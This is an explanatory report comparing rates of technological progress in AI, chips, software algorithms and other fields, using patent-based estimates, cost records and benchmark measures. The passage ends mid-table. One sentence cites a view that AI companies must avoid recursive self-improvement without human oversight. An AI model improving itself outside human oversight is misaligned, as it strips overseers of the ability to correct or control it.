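# Is AI Progressing Faster than Other Technologies? The Evidence from Software and Computing

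## What it means for one technology to progress faster than another

A technology's rate of progress is how fast some chosen measure of it improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the corn that an acre yields. These rates differ greatly between fields. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil writes that American corn yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950, and that most gains in energy, materials and transport are between 1.5% and 3% a year.

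Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that runs on chips, so forecasters want to know whether it will progress as quickly as software and chips have, or more slowly, as other technologies have. If AI progresses at the pace of software, forecasts based on engines, drugs and power plants will predict advances too late, possibly by decades. Forecasts based on chips can also predict advances too early. Smil calls Moore's law a curse because it has led people to expect hypersonic aircraft and tailored cancer cures as quickly as better microchips, when transistor density is "no guide to technical progress generally".

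### Rates and how to convert them

The yearly improvement factor is the ratio of a performance measure to its value one year earlier, so 1.5× means a 50% improvement. The doubling time is how long the measure takes to double at its current rate. A doubling time of T years gives a yearly factor of 2^(1/T), and a yearly factor of g gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln g years.

Suppose one technology doubles its performance every two years, a factor of 1.41 a year, while another improves by 5% a year. After ten years, the first is 32 times better and the second is 1.63 times better. The second would need about 71 years to improve 32-fold, which is why forecasters care so much about choosing the right comparison.

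When growth is fast, annual and continuous compounding give noticeably different percentages. Smil gives the growth rate of chips as 46% a year, for a doubling time of 18 months. That is the continuously compounded rate (ln 2 divided by 1.5), but a quantity that doubles in 18 months is 59% larger after one year (a factor of 1.59×). At 2% a year the two conventions hardly differ. Falling prices also need to be converted. If a price drops 40% in a year, the same money buys 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as much.

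| Rate as usually stated | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Improvement after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.02× | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 5% a year | 1.05× | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| Doubles every two years | 1.41× | 2 years | 32 times |
| Doubles every 18 months | 1.59× | 1.5 years | 102 times |
| Price falls 40% a year | 1.67× | 1.4 years | 165 times |

Engineers and economists often describe progress instead with the experience curve, or Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. The learning rate is not measured per year, so converting it into a yearly factor requires knowing how fast production grows. A technology can look fast simply because people are buying much more of it. With a learning rate of 20%, a product whose cumulative output doubles every two years improves by 1.12× a year,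 while one whose cumulative output takes ten years to double improves by only 1.02×.

### Fast bits and slow atoms

Many people believe that computing is the exception among modern technologies. The investor Peter Thiel has argued since about 2008 that progress in computing hides a slowdown in technology generally. Fortune (2014) quotes him describing forty years of "enormous progress in the world of bits" and rather less in the world of atoms, meaning energy, transport, medicine and space travel. In a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, Thiel said that in 1967 the word "technology" covered rockets, supersonic aircraft, new crops and new medicines as well as computers, but that it now usually means computers.

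The economist Tyler Cowen gave the slowdown its common name with his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, and the economist Robert Gordon made the longest statistical case for it. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) reports that output per hour in the United States grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62% a year from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, the earlier rate would multiply output per hour by four and the later rate by 2.2. Gordon attributes the difference to invention being narrower after 1970, when he thinks it went mostly into entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

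Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, made the obvious objection to this argument before he changed his mind. He objected that any period will look slow if you leave out its fastest field, and some field always has to be the fastest. He explains in The Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation* that he was persuaded because progress used to be broader. By his count, about five technological revolutions were under way at once in the decades around 1900, in fields such as energy, transport, medicine and manufacturing, compared with one in the decades since 1970.

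Others argue that computing may have done far more good than gross domestic product (GDP) shows, because GDP leaves out most of the benefit of free services such as web search. Critics have good replies to this. Gordon answers that GDP missed even more before 1970, including the benefits of running water, indoor bathrooms and the fall in infant mortality. Cowen and Southwood add that countries with small technology sectors also slowed down, that the American sector is too small to explain the whole gap, and that the slowdown began in 1973, before there was much of a sector to undercount.

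Productivity may not be the right measure of invention. Gordon uses total factor productivity, the growth that remains after he subtracts the contributions of education and capital, and calls it the best proxy available. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that nobody should use it to measure innovation. Cowen concedes part of the point in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), where he expected the recovery that vaccines made possible to be counted mainly as extra inputs, although science had caused it.

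How fast aviation has progressed depends on what is measured. Smil calculates that intercontinental travel sped up by 5.6% a year between the ocean liners of 1900 and the Boeing 707 of 1958, and that its speed has barely changed since. Thiel also uses aircraft speed as his measure. But Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, whose study Fortune (2025) describes, counted deaths per passenger boarding. They found one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement, or about 1.08× a year, over a period when speed stagnated.

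The choice of measure can decide whether a field looks stagnant, but even on the measure favorable to aviation, it progresses far more slowly than chips, at 1.08× against 1.41×.

People who hold the stagnation view also disagree about its cause, which affects what they should expect of AI. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* contrasts Thiel, who blames regulation and fear of risk, with Smil, who regards the burst of invention in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as an anomaly. On Thiel's account, a field can progress quickly because it faces little regulation or fear, and it could slow down if that changed. Cowen has grown more hopeful. In 2020 he thought the stagnation was almost certainly over in biomedicine but was less sure about other fields, and in 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that AI has a clear path for further progress.

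### Inputs, performance, cost and value

People disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Gordon's productivity figures measure what an economy gets out of its technology, whereas a transistor count describes the technology itself. It helps to distinguish four levels.

Inputs are the money, researchers and, for AI, compute (the arithmetic that computers carry out) used to develop a technology. Increasing these inputs often leads to progress, but is not itself progress. Corn yields, for example, have kept growing, but the OECD, drawing on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, notes that only a substantial expansion of agricultural research sustained the growth. A technology can therefore improve by a steady 2% a year while each researcher contributes less to the improvement.

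Technical performance is what the device or program can do, such as the speed of an aircraft or the share of test questions that an AI system answers correctly. Cost at fixed performance is the price of reaching a set standard, whichever product is used. Value to users is what people gain from using the technology. A review of Gordon's book in Democracy Journal quotes him distinguishing the pace of innovation from its impact. He holds that the main benefits of digital technology had already arrived by 2004. Market evidence is needed to judge how far economic effects lag behind AI capability.

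AI services can lead on one of these levels and lag on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the list prices of AI systems for text and code from January 2025 to July 2026. The average price of the systems on sale rose by about 7% a year. The price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (a yearly factor of 1.67×, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59% for the fall), because stronger new systems kept arriving at roughly the price of the old ones. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. A system that produces more text to reach an answer costs more to use even if each word is cheap, and the available counts of that text come from a single measurement in mid-2026, so the trend per task remains unknown.

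### The AI capabilities in question, and their missing unit

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts those parameters, using large amounts of data, until the model performs well. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The frontier is the best performance any system has reached by a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and use.

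Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Software efficiency is how little training compute a given capability requires. The research group Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Gains in software efficiency therefore lower the cost at fixed performance, and are the closest AI counterpart to a falling price per unit of computing.

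The AI skills that matter most to the forecast are software engineering, scientific research, mathematics and long tasks that a model carries out without supervision, because they go into building the next model. If models do more of that work, each one could speed up the development of the next. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) identifies recursive self-improvement without human oversight as what AI companies must avoid. Epoch AI uses four measures to examine whether AI capabilities have accelerated, and one of them is a mathematics index.

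The same gain on an AI test can look small or large depending on how it is calculated, a difficulty that does not arise with chips or corn. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The last step was a 4% relative increase in the score, but a 28% cut in wrong answers. It also closed more than half of the remaining distance to the realistic maximum, which is about 93% because some questions contain errors. The test gives no basis for choosing among these measures, and a model near the ceiling can keep improving without scoring higher.

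In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) get around the ceiling on benchmark scores by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. They then find the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. Because the formula uses only the difference C − D, adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues place it at the difficulty of one easy benchmark. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a ratio of 1.66. Adding 10 to every value would change the ratio to 1.09. The gap would still be 1.05 units, but its size depends on the unit, which they also had to choose. A capability index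 therefore has no yearly improvement factor, and its slope cannot be compared with the 1.41× per year of Moore's law.

A scale with an arbitrary starting point can still be useful. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that the metre and the degree of temperature also began as agreements about reference points. They regard hours of human work as a more meaningful scale for AI than raw scores, but warn that the people who supply the timings are a narrow sample. Time horizons use this scale to rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, so a doubling means that the model can complete tasks that take people twice as long. This may not mean that its ability has doubled. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up in 2024 by 90% on its own index but by 40% on time horizons.

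Leading AI companies have not agreed on how to measure progress either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity as a common measure in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, welcomed the proposal but noted that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of the progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still grew about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%,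 though Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

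## Studies that compare improvement rates across all technologies

An index of AI capability doesn't give a yearly improvement factor, but many older technologies have decades of records in physical units or prices. Two groups have gathered these records to compare fields. Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mostly collected technical performance, such as the energy stored per kilogram of battery. J. Doyne Farmer and his coworkers, at the Santa Fe Institute and later at Oxford, collected unit costs. Magee's group then used patents to estimate rates for technologies that nobody had measured, including nearly all software. Those estimates rank software as improving faster than every other field, but they are much less certain than the measurements.

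### Measured performance

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covers 28 technological domains. A domain is a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles, so incandescent lamps and LEDs are separate domains although both give light. In all 28, the logarithm of performance rose in a nearly straight line, which means performance grew roughly exponentially.

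The slope of that line is the improvement rate, k. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) defines it by the equation q = q₀e^(k(t − t₀)), where q is performance in year t and q₀ is performance in a reference year t₀. These studies usually report k as a percentage, but it is an exponent. A k of 0.365, or "36.5% a year", multiplies performance by e^0.365, or 1.44, each year. A k of 100% multiplies it by 2.72 each year, not 2.

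The 28 rates listed in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* by Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) range from 3.1% for electric motors (1.03× a year) to 65.1% for optical transmission of information (1.92×). Computing and communication technologies are mostly near the top. Processor chips improved at 36.3% (1.44×) and wireless transmission at 50.4% (1.66×), while combustion engines, batteries, wind turbines and solar panels all improved at between 5% and 10%. Two kinds of medical scanner are also near the top: computed tomography improved about as fast as chips, at 36.7%, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) improved faster, at 47.5%.

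Some of these differences come from how the researchers built the measures. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, give the unit for each series. The battery measure is a single quantity, watt-hours per kilogram. The MRI measure multiplies together improvements in resolution, speed and price, so their growth rates add up, and it would reach 47.5% a year if each improved by only about 16%. The optical transmission measure also combines three quantities (data rate, distance and cost). The chip series is a plain count of transistors, so its 36.3% is more impressive than the same rate would be for MRI.

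The improvement rate for aircraft, measured as passengers carried multiplied by speed, is 12.2% (1.13×). The series has 12 data points from 1926 to 1975, a period when airliners were getting larger and faster, and it ends soon after their speed levelled off. It therefore represents aviation's best half-century fairly but is a poor guide to later progress. The 28 domains include no spacecraft.

Zhu's estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI capability fell by 40% a year corresponds to a k of 0.51, which would rank second among the 28 technologies, behind optical transmission. But this estimate is very uncertain. Zhu's range for the price fall gives a k anywhere from 0.11, about the rate of solar panels, to 0.89, faster than anything Magee's group measured. Zhu also had 18 months of price data, compared with decades of data for most of the 28.

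### Cost records and how far they can be extrapolated

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well trends of this kind predict the unit costs of 62 technologies. They fitted several proposed laws to the data from before a past date, then compared the resulting forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, closely followed by the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

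Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tie because they are equivalent when production grows exponentially, an explanation Nagy and colleagues credit to Devendra Sahal. For example, if cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year and cumulative production grows at 30%, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −1/3. Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts cost by about 21%, and both laws fit perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction. We therefore can't tell from the cost records whether a technology would keep improving if people stopped expanding production of it. This is a real gap in the evidence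 for AI, where spending has grown very quickly.

Nagy and colleagues also disputed a remark by Bill Gates that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". In their data exponential improvement was common, even for beer, but information technology improved faster.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned the trend into a forecast with error bars. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

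y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is improving, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a fixed trend line and assumed that cost would return to it after a bad year. In a random walk, each shock is permanent because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended.

The size of the forecast error follows from this. If a forecaster estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

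(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers a longer period than the record. With five yearly changes and a 20-year forecast, the typical error is about 14 times K. With 20 yearly changes, it falls to about 7 times K. Most AI records are short, which seriously limits long-range forecasts based on them.

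Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The model fit the data once they allowed for that correlation. They also found some evidence that, at horizons beyond about 11 years, costs fell more slowly than forecast.

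They also found that fast-improving technologies are more erratic. On their fitted line, a technology with a rate of 50% a year has yearly shocks of about 0.40 in the logarithm, against 0.06 for one with a rate of 5%. In a ten-year forecast based on ten years of data for each, with the correlation included, the fast technology should become about 150 times cheaper, with a range of one standard deviation from 14 to 1,600 times. The slow one should become 1.6 times cheaper, with a range of 1.2 to 2.3. A forecaster can therefore be confident about which technology will be ahead but very uncertain about the size of the gap.

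Five of the 53 technologies have rates of 36% or more: DNA sequencing at 84% (2.32× a year), hard disks at 58% (1.79×), transistors at 50% (1.65×), memory chips at 45% (1.57×) and laser diodes at 36% (1.43×). The other 48 all have rates of 12% or less, and the median of all 53 is about 7%. The five fastest are all computer hardware or electronics except DNA sequencing, whose record covers only the years after 2001.

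This sample has its own biases. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and they class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, with most of that data coming from a 1972 book. The median therefore describes the postwar chemical industry better than technology in general. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. If they had kept these 13, the gap between computing and everything else would look wider.

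A steady trend may not last, even after 20 or 30 years of progress. In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), AI Impacts examined 11 performance series and found 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of which lasted decades. AI Impacts chose these series as examples of progress stopping and judged the plateaus by eye, so the count does not measure how often progress stops in general.

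### From 30 measured technologies to 1,757

Performance records exist for only a few technologies. Anuraag Singh, a member of Magee's group, told MIT News that people have rarely measured performance in large fields such as software and clinical medicine (*A comprehensive study of technological change*). In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to fill this gap by estimating each technology's improvement rate from its patents.

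Singh and colleagues began by sorting patents into domains. The US patent office and the international system each assign classes to a patent, and patents that share both a US class and an international class tend to concern the same technology. Benson and Magee had used this overlap to identify milling machine patents, for example, as those in both US class 409 and international class B23C. Singh and colleagues extended the idea to the entire US system and obtained 1,757 domains.

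Triulzi and Magee then measured how central each domain's sources are in the network of patent citations. A patent is central if many chains of citations pass through it, linking earlier inventions to later ones. Older patents have had more time to gather citations, and some fields cite more than others, so they compared each patent's score with its score in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network, then ranked it among patents filed in the same year. For each domain, they averaged the ranks of the patents that its patents cite. Their hypothesis is that a technology improves quickly if it can draw on inventions that connect many fields.

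Finally, they converted centrality into an improvement rate using a regression on 30 technologies with measured rates: the earlier 28, plus magnetic materials and hybrid corn. They compared possible predictors by repeatedly fitting the regression to a random half of the 30 and testing it on the rest, and centrality performed best. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) reports that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in measured rates. Singh and colleagues then applied the regression to all 1,757 domains.

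The average estimated improvement rate was 19.2% a year (1.21×), and 82.7% of domains were below 25% (1.28×). Only 201 domains, about one in nine, improved faster than the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues use for chips. The 20 fastest domains were all related to software, and the highest estimate was 228.8%.

| Domain or group | Estimated k | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest domain | 228.8% | 9.9× |
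| Threshold for chips | 36.5% | 1.44× |
| Average of all domains | 19.2% | 1.21× |
| Engines | 14.0% | 1.15× |
| Batteries | 13.3% | 1.14× |
| Drugs (two domains) | 7.1% and 8.9% | 1.07× and 1.09× |
| Enzymes | 5.6% | 1.06× |

Singh and colleagues' tables do not include aircraft or spacecraft. The nearest substitute is from Triulzi and Magee, who used the same method to estimate a rate of 5.9% (1.06×) for aircraft, about half the measured rate.

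The journal version, *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), keeps the 1,757 domains, which contain 97.2% of US patents, but now calls the rates "predicted". The overall pattern stayed the same. MIT News reports that more than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year and that those improving faster than chips are mostly based on software and algorithms. However, the highest rate is now 216% (8.7× a year) and belongs to a different domain, which covers exchanging information across several channels. The article also gives two rates for chips, 36.5% and 42%. The higher one is probably an ordinary annual percentage, since Moore's law amounts to 41% a year.

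### How far to trust the patent estimates

The most direct test of the patent estimates is to compare them with measured rates for the 30 technologies that have both. This test is lenient because the regression was fitted to these same technologies, but nine of the 30 estimates are still off by more than a factor of two. The table gives a selection from Triulzi and Magee, with yearly factors in brackets.

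| Technology | Measured k | Patent estimate of k |
|---|---|---|
| Optical transmission | 65.1% (1.92×) | 37.5% (1.45×) |
| Processor chips | 36.3% (1.44×) | 43.6% (1.55×) |
| Electronic computation | 33.0% (1.39×) | 102.0% (2.77×) |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% (1.34×) | 12.4% (1.13×) |
| Aircraft | 12.2% (1.13×) | 5.9% (1.06×) |
| Batteries | 7.0% (1.07×) | 12.1% (1.13×) |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% (1.06×) | 12.4% (1.13×) |
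| Hybrid corn | 1.2% (1.01×) | 4.8% (1.05×) |

The error for electronic computation is the most worrying for any conclusion about software. This domain, measured in calculations per second, has the highest centrality of the 30, and the regression overestimates its rate threefold. The curve is also very steep at that level of centrality. Triulzi and Magee's figures imply that a rise of ten percentile points multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.85. On that curve, a domain with an estimate above 102% is more central than every technology in the training set, so the regression is extrapolating from a point where its estimate was already far too high.

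None of the 30 measured series covered software, so they could not correct this. The top estimate, 228.8%, is three and a half times the fastest measured rate, 65.1%. At that rate, software would improve by 9.9× a year and be almost nine billion times better after a decade, which is hard to believe on any ordinary measure of what a program does. If the estimate were too high by the same factor as the one for electronic computation, the true rate would be about 74%, or 2.1× a year. A single case doesn't justify that correction, but it gives an idea of how large the error could be. It is much safer to claim that software is among the fast-improving technologies than to give a particular rate for it.

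The drug figures are weak for a similar reason. The training set contains no drugs, and its only medical technologies are scanners and genome sequencing. The method also put genome sequencing at less than half its measured rate. It is unclear whether an 8.9% yearly improvement in a drug would mean more lives saved, fewer side effects or a lower cost per patient. Batteries and engines do have measured rates, which are about half the patent estimates or less.

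Patents are an uneven record of invention. Benson and Magee point out that the law does not allow patents on some discoveries, such as Maxwell's equations, and that companies keep some inventions secret. Both problems affect software, where programmers can also publish an algorithm or release code without patenting it. Patenting practices can also change. When Barry and colleagues applied the method to hybrid corn, patents filed before 2008 gave an improvement rate of 1.5%, which agreed well with yields in field trials. Seed companies changed their patenting practices from 2008, and estimates that included later patents no longer matched the trials, although the corn itself had not changed in a comparable way.

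Singh and colleagues used patents only up to June 2015, before the language models behind current AI systems existed, so their software estimates cover older kinds of program. Magee and his coauthors also have a commercial interest in the method, since they applied for a patent on it and founded a company to use it. That does not make the results wrong, but an independent test against measured rates of software improvement would be valuable.

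Singh and colleagues also report that the size of a domain, counted in patents, explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates. If that is right, the number of people working in a field does not by itself explain how fast it improves. Features of the technology may explain more, such as how many parts of a design have to change together. However, the rates are estimated rather than measured, and the comparison is between fields, so it does not show whether a given field would speed up if more people joined it, as AI companies are betting theirs will.

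### Patent-based rates for AI subfields

Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, applied the same approach to branches of applied and industrial AI. They estimated each branch's improvement rate from its centrality in the citation network and used the results to judge which methods would matter most in future. These methods include rule-based machine learning, in which a program learns explicit rules from data; multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks together; meta-learning, in which a model learns how to learn new tasks; and knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form a program can reason with.

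This forecast has a mixed record so far. Modern language models learn many tasks at once, so multi-task learning was a good choice. But the leading companies have made their recent gains mainly with very large neural networks, trained on text and then by reinforcement learning, rather than with explicit rules. Rezazadegan and colleagues had no measured rates to check their estimates against because, as they write, no precise method exists for comparing the performance of different AI methods. Their study can suggest which branches of AI draw on the most central inventions, but it cannot establish how fast any of them is improving. Direct measurements of programs and models are better evidence of that.

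## The historical record of computer chips and algorithms

Researchers have measured computers directly for decades, so they don't have to infer the pace of hardware progress from patents. They have less data on software. Most of it covers algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow, and shows how much less work a better algorithm needs to solve the same problem. Those gains are the closest historical parallel to gains in AI software efficiency.

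### The cost of a calculation since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced the cost of a calculation from the clerks of 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. He gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, and measured speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80. He included both the cost of the machine, spread over its working life, and the cost of running it. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after adjusting for inflation.

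Most of the fall in the cost of computation came after 1944. Mechanical calculators had improved by about 1.03× a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. From 1945 to 1980 a dollar bought 1.45× as much computation each year, and after 1980 it bought 1.90× as much. (Nordhaus gives these as continuous rates of 37% and 64%.) The pace varied from 1.24× a year in the decade after 1975 to 2.10× in the decade after 1985. Computing had already been improving quickly for 20 years when Gordon Moore described his law in 1965, and it kept improving as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. Fast progress therefore did not depend on one way of building a computer, although chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to sustain it.

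No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several, using addition speed for the early devices, then formulas that include memory, then sets of standard programs. Linked measures can drift over time, so he checked his index by having a 1.7 GHz personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The index had put it at 410 billion, which is very close for a series this long.

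The US government's price index for personal computers implies much slower progress, with an improvement of 1.33× a year for 1990–2004, compared with 1.78× for 1990–2002 in Nordhaus's series. The official index tracks the price of a computer's components and features, whereas Nordhaus tracks the price of the calculations it performs. Buyers also pay for much besides calculation. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 cost of a Dell computer. The official index may be the better guide to what shoppers got for their money, but Nordhaus's series is more relevant to AI developers because they are buying calculation.

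### Slower processors and faster AI chips

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this approach to 2022, using chip prices instead of the prices of whole computers. They began with the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, and measured its performance with standard programs from an industry body called SPEC. Some SPEC scores measure how quickly a chip finishes one task, and others measure how many tasks it completes in a given time when running several at once.

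These two kinds of score diverged after about 2004, when chips became too hot to keep raising their clock speeds. Manufacturers instead began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help with many tasks at once but do little to speed up a single task. The table shows how much more computation a dollar bought each year.

| Chip and measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
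|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, many whole-number tasks at once | 1.80× | 1.29× | 1.12× |
| CPU, one whole-number task | 1.29× | 1.15× | 1.06× |
| CPU, average of four SPEC scores | 1.57× | 1.23× | 1.03× |
| Graphics chips (from 2006) | no data | 1.39× | 1.21× |
| Official US price index for chips | 1.06× | 1.05× | 1.03× |

Coyle and Hampton print these rates as percentages, but the figures are base-10 logarithms. Their "19.5%" for 2000–2005 is a logarithm of 0.195, which equals the 1.57× in the table. A reader who took the figures as ordinary percentages would think computing had progressed far more slowly than it did.

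The CPU average of 1.03× after 2015 probably understates progress. Performance on one of the four scores, for single tasks with decimal numbers, became about 15% more expensive each year, while the other three together improved by about 1.09×. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI developers' demand for chips that handle decimals well may have raised prices, as did shortages during the pandemic. Even so, improvement slowed on every measure in the table after 2015.

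Progress in graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel, slowed much less. Developers now train most AI models on GPUs and similar chips. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing people do on each type of chip, so they tried several assumptions, which gave combined rates of 1.04× to 1.21× for 2015–2022. The size of the slowdown therefore depends mainly on which chips a given user relies on.

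The rate of progress in GPUs also depends on the precision of the numbers they handle. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers the leading maker's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed doubled every 1.43 years (1.62× a year) for 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work, but only every 2.05 to 3.79 years (1.40× to 1.20×) for the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations often need. The size and bandwidth of their memory grew by about 1.23× a year, and their prices by 1.15×. Per dollar, 16-bit speed therefore grew by 1.41× a year, the same rate as Moore's law, but memory grew by only about 1.07×. At that rate, the performance per dollar of a program that spends its time waiting for data would have improved only slightly faster than the average traditional industry.

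Epoch AI has the most recent estimate for AI chips. It divides the total computing power of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, so popular chips count for more. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's new Blackwell generation.

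Three years with one big change of chip generation is a short period for fitting a trend. However, Epoch AI also reports that NVIDIA's GB300 (2025) offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 (2016), which is also 1.49× a year. Both estimates use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, so they look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

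In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 1.49× as the current rate. It also reported that training compute was growing 5× a year, so most of that growth must come from buying more chips and running them for longer. On price alone, AI chips are keeping up with Moore's law, while ordinary processors have fallen well behind it.

### Six early records of algorithms

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was one of the first attempts to compare progress in algorithms with progress in hardware. Grace collected records for logic puzzles, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and planning problems, and machine learning. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

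Few of her records convert to a yearly factor of improvement. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half of that. Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year, and the largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year. In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking steeply. Speeds are easier to compare. In competitions, programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, became 5% to 15% faster each year (1.05× to 1.15×). Some programs for mixed-integer programming, a kind of planning problem, doubled in speed each year.

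Grace warns that people tend to write about the algorithms that have improved most. She trusts competitions more than histories because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. Histories of SAT programs also show faster progress than the competitions. Her average is therefore more likely too high than too low.

Algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates, which is odd because different people work on them. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of which are hard to explore until computers get faster. If so, a slowdown in chips would eventually slow progress in algorithms too.

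### Half of algorithm families barely improved

Six fields are too few to show what is typical. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) identified 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of steps in the worst case grows as the problem gets larger. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

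When the problem size n doubles, an O(n) algorithm needs about twice as many steps, and an O(n²) algorithm needs about four times as many. Asymptotic complexity leaves out constant multipliers, so 4n steps and n steps both count as O(n).

The gain from a better algorithm grows with the size of the problem, n. Suppose you want to find which of n points on a map is nearest to you. The simplest method checks every point. A method that organises the points in advance can find the answer in about log₂ n steps. These step counts match the gains that Sherry and Thompson report for this family, from 15× at n = 100 to about 4 million× at n = 100 million. The last column spreads the gain over 40 years, a period chosen only for illustration.

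| Points (n) | Steps, old method | Steps, new method | Gain | Yearly factor over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6.6 | 15× | 1.07× |
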